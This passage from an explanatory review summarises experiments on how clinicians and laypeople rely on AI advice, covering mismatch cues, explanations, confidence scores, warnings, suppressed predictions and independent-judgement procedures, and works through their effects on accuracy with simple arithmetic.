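In the first experiment, the physicians' treatment choices made the error harder to see. The average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover without the drug. The overall recovery rates would also have seemed to confirm the labels. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of "high sensitivity" patients and 48% of "low sensitivity" patients would recover, because more of the first group received the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician would have had to compare from memory how often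 treated patients recovered in the two groups.

This doesn't explain the second experiment, where the average physician left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway. The physicians had seen plenty of evidence that patients did just as well without the drug.

After the first experiment, physicians rated the AI as fairly reliable, with an average of 3.65 out of 5. Those who rated it higher, or who had a more positive attitude to AI, did not follow its labels more closely. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern of treatment and belief among members of the public.

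The task was much simpler than medical practice. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the AI's label, and the researchers didn't tell them whether anyone had validated the system. In practice, a doctor could order a test or ask a colleague. The experiments also had no group without labels, so they can't show how well physicians would have judged the drug without the AI.

The results still make it doubtful that clinicians will discover a faulty AI just by watching their patients' outcomes. Software could compare those outcomes and report that the labels made no difference. But Vinas and colleagues didn't show anyone such a report, so it is unclear how many physicians would have believed it.

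### Showing what each data source implies

Many AI systems combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and blood results, into one prediction. An interface can also show what each source implies on its own, so users can see when the sources conflict. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. The participants judged whether a car's asking price was reasonable or too high, and none took part as clinicians.

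An AI gave every participant its overall verdict on each of 16 cars, and this verdict was right for 75% of them. Depending on the group, participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the technical details alone, written explanations, or both.

| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | Final accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% | 0.31 |
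| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% | 0.23 |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% | 0.32 |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

Participants with the richest display were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those with the simplest. They were only slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice (d′ was 0.38 versus 0.31). They were mainly more willing to accept the AI's advice, right or wrong (c was −0.56 versus −0.31). In the stroke study, the mismatch cue raised d′ by about 1.0 and left c almost unchanged.

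Again, which display is better depends on how often the AI is correct. Results with the richest display were 9.6 points higher than with the simplest when the AI's advice was correct, and 8.4 points lower when it was wrong. Given those differences, the simplest display is better overall if the AI is right in fewer than 8.4/(9.6 + 8.4), or about 47%, of cases.

Even a good AI system can produce some kinds of output that are wrong more often than right. In the evaluation by Tuttle and colleagues, most of the patients whom the Epic Sepsis Model flagged did not have sepsis. A richer display that made doctors more willing to accept such alerts would lead to more wrong decisions about those patients.

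Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the two separate verdicts agreed for half and conflicted for the rest. They expected the separate verdicts to help most when the two conflicted. The results were the opposite, as these figures for the groups with and without separate verdicts show.

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts agree** | | |
| Correct advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
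| Wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Verdicts conflict** | | |
| Correct advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants were more likely to accept the advice when they saw the separate verdicts agree, but seeing them conflict made almost no difference. This is only weak evidence against mismatch cues, because the researchers deliberately kept the AI correct 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. A conflict therefore did not signal a higher chance of error, and participants lost nothing by ignoring it. They also received no guidance on what a conflict meant and never learned which of their answers were right.

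The agreement was just as uninformative, but participants still acted on it. Both verdicts came from the same AI model, so they could share mistakes. A sepsis model and a NEWS2 score can also share mistakes when they use the same observations.

Unlike the car participants, the stroke participants saw conflicts that predicted errors, in a display meant to reveal likely AI failures. They were also mostly health workers grading movements rather than car buyers judging prices. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference made the conflict useful in one and ineffective in the other. Repeating the car experiment with conflicts that predicted errors, and a note telling participants so, would be informative.

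### How intensive-care doctors deal with contradictions

Counts of accepted and overridden advice don't explain why a doctor investigates one contradiction and dismisses another. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues asked 25 physicians completing specialist training in intensive care to think aloud as they planned treatment for four real patients with sepsis. For three of the patients, the physicians saw information from an AI that searched past records for 100 similar cases. Depending on the display, the AI listed typical or unusual features of the patient, estimated risks, reported what earlier doctors had done, or recommended a treatment.

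The researchers chose difficult cases with no agreed right answer, and only five or six physicians saw each display for a given patient. The study can therefore show how physicians reason about conflicting information but not whether this information improves their decisions.

For one patient, the AI highlighted a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with intravenous fluids. But her notes recorded a recent ultrasound that showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this flag searched for other signs of heart trouble. They concluded that the disease had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who worked on this case without AI gave her more than a litre.

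The flag made the physicians check, and checking led them to a different decision from the one the flag had seemed to imply. A cue meant to prompt fresh judgement should work this way, although nobody knows whether the extra fluid was the better choice. In the COPD experiments by Jussupow and colleagues, the physicians who reached the right diagnosis had also usually gone back to the evidence for both answers.

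Physicians were less receptive when the AI contradicted a treatment they favoured. For a patient with low blood pressure and failing kidneys, the AI's data suggested that withholding both fluids and vasopressors would give the best outcome. One physician disagreed and, while explaining why, thought of a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease, which strengthened the case for vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "justified rejection" and count it as useful because it moved the decision forward. But a doctor who looks only for reasons to reject the AI's advice can probably find some even when the advice is right.

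Other physicians ignored predictions that they couldn't make sense of. They rarely accepted information that conflicted with their first assessment, and only after it led them to a new explanation of the patient's condition. One was surprised that stopping both fluids and vasopressors appeared to give the best result, then realised that a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure. That physician still gave some fluid but planned to stop treatment if the patient improved.

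This suggests that a mismatch cue should give the doctor evidence to reason with. For the 68-year-old woman in the sepsis example, a message saying only that the rule and the model disagree would leave the doctor to find out why. A list of the measurements behind her NEWS2 score would let the doctor consider whether dehydration could explain her fast pulse and low blood pressure, and whether it could also explain her rapid breathing.

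Even naming an option can influence a decision. For another patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. A cue that shows the rule's answer beside the AI's could have a similar effect, whatever the doctor thinks of the rule.

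Sivaraman and colleagues also observed six intensive-care teams and interviewed their members. Clinicians distinguished between decisions that depend on judgement, such as how much fluid to give, and decisions that guidelines largely settle, such as starting antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis. For the second kind, they wanted AI to confirm what they were doing and did not expect it to change their minds.

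If ward doctors think the same way, most would treat the woman with a NEWS2 score of 7 whatever the model predicted, so a cue reminding them of the score would change few decisions. The cue could matter more for staff who don't know the guideline well, and one experienced clinician suggested a tool for such colleagues.

Some of the physicians also wanted to form their own impression before seeing what the AI considered unusual. They thought this information would be most useful later, if the patient did not improve or new results changed the clinical picture.

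### When no flag appears

Clinicians may also take the absence of a flag as a sign that the advice is correct, in which case they will probably check it less. Some of that confidence is justified, because an informative cue makes AI errors less common among unflagged cases. It becomes false reassurance when clinicians accept errors they would have caught without the cue system.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for a related problem, in which clinicians treat a missing alert or a low-risk result as positive evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of how often the system misses disease. This can lead to the errors of omission described earlier. They add that when a radiologist misses a lung nodule that the software also missed, the hospital records the radiologist's error but not the software's contribution to it.

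Karraz and Shahin argue that making clinicians commit to their own judgement first can't prevent this, because there is no recommendation on the screen to trigger the extra step. That may be true of an alarm on a ward, but a radiologist in an AI-second workflow can record a judgement on every X-ray before seeing any output, whether or not the software then flags something. Their argument rests on psychological theory and invented examples, and they haven't tested it on clinicians.

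The car experiment is the closest evidence, because visible agreement between the separate verdicts resembles a screen with no mismatch flag. Participants who saw that agreement overrode a quarter of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when it was hidden.

A quiz tournament offers a more distant parallel. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who answered questions in teams and then saw suggestions from two AI systems. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. The players seem to have favored the suggestion that agreed with them.

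Sivaraman and colleagues saw no sign that a list of features typical of similar patients influenced the intensive-care physicians. But the physicians did become more confident when the AI's output matched their own plan. One found "a little reassurance" in seeing that most earlier doctors had made the same choice. Agreement with a doctor's own view may therefore be more reassuring than a general sign that nothing is unusual, although the study was too small to establish this.

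Reassurance can raise overall accuracy and still lead clinicians to accept more AI errors. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 unflagged cases and the AI is wrong in 80 of them, close to the rate in the earlier example with independent errors. If clinicians behaved like the car buyers, visible agreement would lead them to accept 736 correct predictions instead of 651, but to override only 20 wrong ones instead of 30. They would make 75 more appropriate decisions overall, but would also accept 10 more AI errors. If those 10 patients had sepsis and the model had labelled them low-risk, the hospital might not consider the overall gain worthwhile.

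The stroke study doesn't show whether this happens with a real mismatch cue, because Lee and Teo don't report separate results for flagged and unflagged videos. Participants accepted more correct advice overall when they had the cue, perhaps because the absence of a flag reassured them, but that average could hide a harmful effect.

For example, suppose the cue flagged three of the four AI errors, and participants overrode 75% of the flagged errors but only 25% of the unflagged ones, compared with about 42% without the cue. Their overall rate would be 62.5%, close to the 62.1% that Lee and Teo found. But the cue could also have produced the same average by making participants more careful with every video.

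To detect false reassurance, researchers would need to compare how often clinicians override wrong advice that the cue doesn't flag, with and without the cue system. These cases are rare. If the AI is wrong for 20% of patients and the cue flags three-quarters of its errors, a trial with 1,000 decisions would include only about 50 such cases.

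## Other ways to signal or limit AI error

A mismatch cue needs a clinical rule to compare with the AI's advice, and many decisions have no such rule. Other methods give clinicians information about the AI's reliability, show them more evidence, or change when or whether they see the advice. Researchers have tested some of these methods only on people without medical training.

| Method | What the clinician sees | Who took part in the tests |
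|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy figure | How often the AI is right across all cases | Members of the public |
| Confidence score, or accuracy on similar cases | How likely the AI is to be right this time | Members of the public |
| Explanation | Why the AI gave this answer | Clinicians, medical students and the public |
| General warning | That AI can be wrong | Non-clinicians, with an invented disease |
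| Counter-explanation | Why this answer may be wrong | Doctors and the public |
| Image retrieval | Confirmed examples of the diagnosis the AI suggests | Physicians |
| Suppression | A note that the AI has withheld a prediction | Clinicians, and simulated clinicians |
| Judgement first | The advice, but only after making a diagnosis | Physicians |
| Independent judgements | Nothing from the AI; a second person settles disagreements | Clinicians and the public, using recorded decisions |

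### Accuracy figures and confidence scores

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared an overall accuracy figure with two signals that vary from case to case. In the study, 272 US adults recruited online judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. Each participant made 10 practice judgements and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether their answer was right. The AI was right 80% of the time.

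One group worked without AI and another saw only its predictions. A third group was also told that the AI was right 80% of the time, and a fourth saw its confidence in each prediction. The last group saw the share of similar people that the AI had classified correctly. To identify similar people, the researchers trained a second model to predict the AI's mistakes, and this model sorted people by their characteristics.

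The table shows each group's accuracy and its odds of accepting advice, relative to the group that saw only predictions. An odds ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to accept the advice.

| What participants saw | Final accuracy | Correct advice | Wrong advice, with a low confidence or similar-case figure | Wrong advice, with a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
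| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Stating the AI's overall accuracy made participants somewhat more willing to accept its advice but hardly changed their results. Participants who saw either case-by-case signal did significantly better than people without AI. They accepted more correct advice, and they rejected more wrong advice when the signal was low. But when the signal was high, they were more likely to accept wrong advice than people who saw no signal. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a misleadingly high signal. Across all errors, neither signal significantly changed how often people accepted wrong advice, so most of the benefit came from accepting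 more correct advice.

When the AI was wrong but confident, participants who saw the similar-case figure were more likely to accept the wrong advice than those who saw only the prediction. They accepted it slightly less often than participants who saw a confidence score, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article that presents this experiment to physicians, describes the figure as especially valuable in these cases, which the original results don't support.

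Other experiments outside medicine have also found benefits from such signals. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) found, in tests with 225 participants, that telling people how an AI performed on particular subgroups of cases could make them more accurate. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reports that showing the AI's uncertainty improved accuracy slightly more than showing only its predictions, though the difference was barely significant.

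The doctor in the sepsis example could use a similar-case figure to learn how often the model's "low risk" predictions had been right for patients whom the rule put at high risk. A mismatch cue doesn't include this information. The figure was 92% in the earlier invented population. A real hospital would need reliable diagnoses for many such patients to calculate it.

### Heat maps and written explanations

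An explanation might help clinicians catch an error by exposing the AI's faulty reasoning. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure in real cases. Half saw heat maps highlighting the parts of each chest X-ray that had most influenced the AI.

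Unaided, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. Participants also saw deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but didn't help clinicians recover from the drop. To recognize the fault from a heat map, a clinician had to understand what heat maps show and why that one was suspicious.

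Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which is easier to understand but may also be more persuasive. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) studied the effect on 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. The laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the physicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses for a skin disease. Participants saw an AI's prediction and confidence level alone, or with similar images, a heat map or a written explanation.

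Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, reports that with written explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Both changes were larger than with any other display. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing than specific ones. Written explanations also made them more confident in their wrong answers.

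The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. They did best with the prediction alone and gained least from written explanations. However, the trade publication DHInsights reports that the difference between these two displays wasn't statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence that explanations make physicians less accurate. Written explanations did help physicians' confidence more closely match whether they were right.

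Xu thinks experts check an explanation against what they already know, while beginners use it to form their opinion. Consistent with this, medical students were more likely than experienced physicians to defer to wrong advice. But the physicians and laypeople had different tasks, which may explain part of the contrast. Physicians could list several diagnoses, so they could add the AI's suggestion without giving up their own, whereas laypeople had to choose between "cancer" and "not cancer". Wrong advice misled radiologists and dermatologists in the experiments described earlier, so this result doesn't show that medical training makes people immune to it.

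Explanations designed for specialists have had mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a system that highlights regions of a mole and names their features in dermatologists' terms. Dermatologists were more confident and trusted the AI more when it gave explanations than when it didn't. But Berger and colleagues re-analysed data from dermatologists and found that explanations hadn't made them more accurate than advice alone. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports improved diagnosis.

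### How far explanations inflate belief in the AI

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured how accurate people assume an AI is, judging by their behavior. Their 257 participants were students at a Chinese teaching hospital, although the paper often calls them physicians. For each of 15 patients, each student divided 100 percentage points among five possible medicines, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The advice was right 73% of the time.

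The size of the change shows how much a student trusted the advice. Suppose a student gives medicine B a 40% chance of being right, and the AI then recommends B. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four medicines, it recommends B with probability 0.73 when B is right and 0.0675 when B is wrong. The odds on B should rise by a factor of 0.73/0.0675, or about 11, so the student should move from 40% to 88%. A student who moves to 95% is treating the AI as if it were right about 88% of the time.

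Students who saw explanations behaved as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when its advice was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Its true accuracy was 73%. Explanations raised the implied accuracy by only 4.3 points, so students overrated the AI even without them.

The nine-point gap suggests that students could partly tell good advice from bad. Explanations made this harder. They led students to change their beliefs more, and this effect was nearly three times as large after wrong advice as after correct advice. Explanations also made students more certain of their answers when the AI was wrong.

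Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. With this AI, the overall gain was about 3.3 points. At the same rates, explanations would lower overall accuracy only if the AI were right in fewer than 44% of cases. Explanations did the most harm to the students best equipped to catch errors, those who were skilled and suitably unsure of themselves. For this group, explanations lowered accuracy by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by only 3.6 when it was right.

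Adding probabilities to the advice didn't stop explanations from lowering accuracy when the AI was wrong. Explanations lowered it by 6.6 points among students who saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another, and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation makes students too certain, despite the doubt expressed by the probabilities. They calculate that hospitals would do better to show explanations only when the AI is very confident, or only to less skilled clinicians, but they didn't test either policy.

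### Warnings and reasons for doubt

A display can remind people that the AI might be wrong, instead of explaining why it might be right. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments on an invented disease. Participants used the proportions of dark and light cells in 60 tissue images to decide whether each patient was ill, with suggestions from an AI that repeatedly made the same type of error. They then classified 25 more images without the AI, so the researchers could see whether they had adopted its bias.

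In the first experiment, participants were less likely to follow wrong suggestions if they had learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than if they had learned that it was right 80% of the time. Both statements give the same error rate, but the first draws attention to errors. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes after it was removed. The third experiment added a group without AI, and participants who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than this group.

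The wording may explain why telling people that the AI was 80% accurate made them more willing to accept advice in the income experiment. But Vicente and Matute also cite work by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer recommendations after learning the AI's accuracy, however the researchers worded it. A general warning, like an overall accuracy figure, applies equally to correct and wrong advice, so it may only make people warier.

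A counter-explanation gives specific reasons why the current advice may be wrong. For example, an AI might suggest bronchitis and then mention symptoms that point to another illness. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested counter-explanations on laypeople answering science questions and on doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. The doctors, recruited online, worked through 30 cases with an AI that was right about 71% of the time. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

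Doctors' trust in the AI affected what they did when they disagreed with it. They switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason matched the AI's explanation to the user's trust. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong. When trust was below 5, it gave reasons for its answer. Across the doctors and laypeople, the reasons against its answer reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%, and the reasons for its answer reduced underreliance by 13–31%. Using both worked better overall than using either alone.

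Counter-explanations helped less when they appeared with every answer, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. Supporting explanations made doctors less accurate when the AI always gave them.

These results come from only 20 doctors in each condition. Users also had to wait 15 seconds before answering when they saw a supporting explanation, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. In a separate test on laypeople, a 10-second pause after the AI's answer, with no explanation, reduced overreliance when their trust was high. The researchers didn't test the pause on doctors.

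The method would also be hard to use on a ward, where doctors rarely learn the right answer immediately and few would rate their trust after every patient. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from users' behaviour but couldn't do so accurately enough.

### Comparing the patient with confirmed images

An AI that reads medical images can show example images of the diagnosis it suggests and let the clinician judge whether the patient's image looks similar. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays: three without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with a heat map, and three with a set of four example images in which physicians had confirmed the suggested disease. The AI diagnosed two-thirds of the X-rays correctly.

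| What physicians saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and confirmed images | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues conclude that the confirmed images worked best. But the images improved accuracy by only 5 points over the diagnosis alone when the AI was right, and the 95% confidence interval for each figure extends about 12 points either way. They made no difference when the AI was wrong.

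Physicians without AI did just as badly on the X-rays where the AI was wrong, so the results don't support the researchers' interpretation that low accuracy on wrong advice is a sign of too much trust in the AI. Those X-rays were probably difficult for people too, which left few right answers for wrong advice to overturn.

The extra images show only the disease the AI suggested, so a physician may look for similarities and overlook another disease that fits better. This experiment couldn't reveal whether that happens. Showing images of two or three competing diagnoses might reduce the problem.

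### Hiding doubtful predictions

If a system can identify predictions that are likely to be wrong, it can hide them. Researchers call this suppression or selective prediction. They have often tested it by simulation, assuming that a clinician who doesn't see a prediction will decide as if there were no AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause it, alone or together, and each has its own treatment. An AI gave a score for each cause.

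Everyone treated three patients without AI and then six with it. At that point, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to use a system that hid the doubtful ones. In place of a hidden score, clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you". They first had to confirm they understood that the hidden prediction might or might not be that the patient had the disease, and that they should make their own assessment. The results below cover only the predictions that the system selected to hide, nearly all of which were wrong.

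| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions recovered part of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. It prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld a prediction missed significantly more treatments than clinicians without AI, contrary to the usual assumption that the two groups would perform alike.

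They may have taken the lack of an AI prediction for a disease as a sign that the disease was absent. The predictions the AI did show may also have drawn their attention away from that disease. For example, a doctor might see a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, then treat the heart failure without considering pneumonia. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment can be more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

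Familiarity with decision-support software might help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used it and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study wasn't large enough to compare the two groups reliably.

The experiment also gave suppression a considerable advantage, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The system therefore hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. A system without the true diagnoses would leave some wrong predictions visible and hide more correct ones.

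Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested a more realistic way of choosing which AI predictions to hide. Using records of emergency patients from two US hospitals, they trained "auditor" models to predict when the main AI would be wrong or uncertain. The main AI predicted which patients would die or need intensive care, and which would return within 30 days of going home.

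No clinicians took part. The researchers took the clinicians' original decisions from the records and used two rules to simulate how they would respond to the AI:

1. A clinician always considers changing a decision if the patient is elderly, takes at least five medicines, has at least five chronic conditions or has a severe complaint. For other patients, the clinician does so 20% of the time.
2. The clinician changes the decision only if the AI predicts a worse outcome than the clinician expected.

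When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the simulated clinicians with suppression did better than the real clinicians working alone, and their decisions were at least as fair to different groups of patients. But the simulation assumes that hiding a prediction returns clinicians to their unaided decision, and Jabbour and colleagues found that it doesn't. The second rule also means that a simulated clinician never accepts false reassurance, so the simulation can't show whether hiding a wrong "low risk" result would help a patient like the woman in the sepsis example.

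### Advice before or after a first judgement

Hospitals can also show every prediction, but only after clinicians have made their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its advice before making a diagnosis. Physicians deferred especially strongly when a written explanation came first. Their resistance to wrong advice therefore seems to depend partly on having already formed an opinion. Zewe reports that the researchers suggest asking users for a diagnosis first and then having the AI point out other possibilities.

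*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with several groups of physicians in diagnosing 82 rare hormonal disorders. The AI's first diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents working alone. Five junior specialists then saw the AI's output and reconsidered their diagnoses. Another three junior specialists and three residents had the AI's output from the start.

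| | Advice after a first diagnosis | Advice from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 junior specialists | 3 junior specialists, 3 residents |
| First diagnosis correct, with AI | 48–56% | 45–62% |
| Physician right and AI wrong, or the reverse | 6–15% of cases | 12–37% of cases |

Physicians were about equally accurate whether they made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice or had the advice from the start. Those who diagnosed first ended up agreeing with the AI more, so they were less likely to catch its errors, but also less likely to be wrong when it was right.

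One possible reason is that physicians who had found a case baffling were ready to accept an answer when they returned to it. The comparison is weak evidence because only 11 physicians took part, the two groups had different levels of experience, and the specialists who saw the advice second were considering each case for a second time. The AI was also much more accurate than they were, so their closer agreement with it could reflect good judgement. Still, together with Schlicker and colleagues' finding that an initial judgement didn't improve overall performance, the comparison suggests that recording a diagnosis first isn't a reliable safeguard by itself.

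### Separate judgements and a tiebreaker

Every method described so far requires clinicians to judge whether to accept the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that removes this task, the hybrid confirmation tree. A clinician and an AI assess the case separately. If their answers match, that answer is final. If they differ, a second person assesses the case without seeing the AI's advice, and the majority answer is final.

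Suppose that each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability p, that their errors are independent, and that there are two possible answers. The procedure's accuracy is then

h·p + h·(1 − p)·h + (1 − h)·p·h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where they disagree and the second person sides with whichever is right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the result is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%.

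Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on recorded judgements from the ten datasets mentioned earlier. In four of them, clinicians looked for skin cancer or bowel lesions, and the other six covered non-medical tasks such as spotting fake videos. The researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI, and calculated what each pair and the AI would have decided together. The procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, and worse in three. No hospital used the procedure for real decisions in this study.

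The advantage came from how the disagreements were resolved. When the AI was correct, the independent tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time, compared with the 34% reported earlier for people who received its advice. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 53% and 20%.

We can apply these rates to the 100 invented patients from earlier. The clinician and the AI were both right about 60 of them. They disagreed about 30, and the AI was right about 20 of those.

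| | People with AI advice | Independent judgements with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed and right | 60 | 60 |
| AI right in the disagreement, final answer right | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Clinician right in the disagreement, final answer right | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| **Total right** | **75** | **79** |

The procedure does better overall because correct advice is more common, but it lets through more of the AI's errors. Across the ten datasets, when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with AI advice. A hospital that mainly wants to catch AI errors might therefore prefer ordinary advice. When the first clinician and the AI make the same mistake, the procedure also accepts it without anyone checking, which affects another 10 patients in this example.

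It also needs more staff, because 22% to 49% of cases required a tiebreaker, depending on the dataset. Accuracy depended on who the tiebreaker was. In the datasets that allowed this comparison, the procedure was 6 to 17 points more accurate than AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third of participants, but 1 to 3 points less accurate when the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the role to senior doctors, who would see only the cases on which a junior colleague and the AI disagree.
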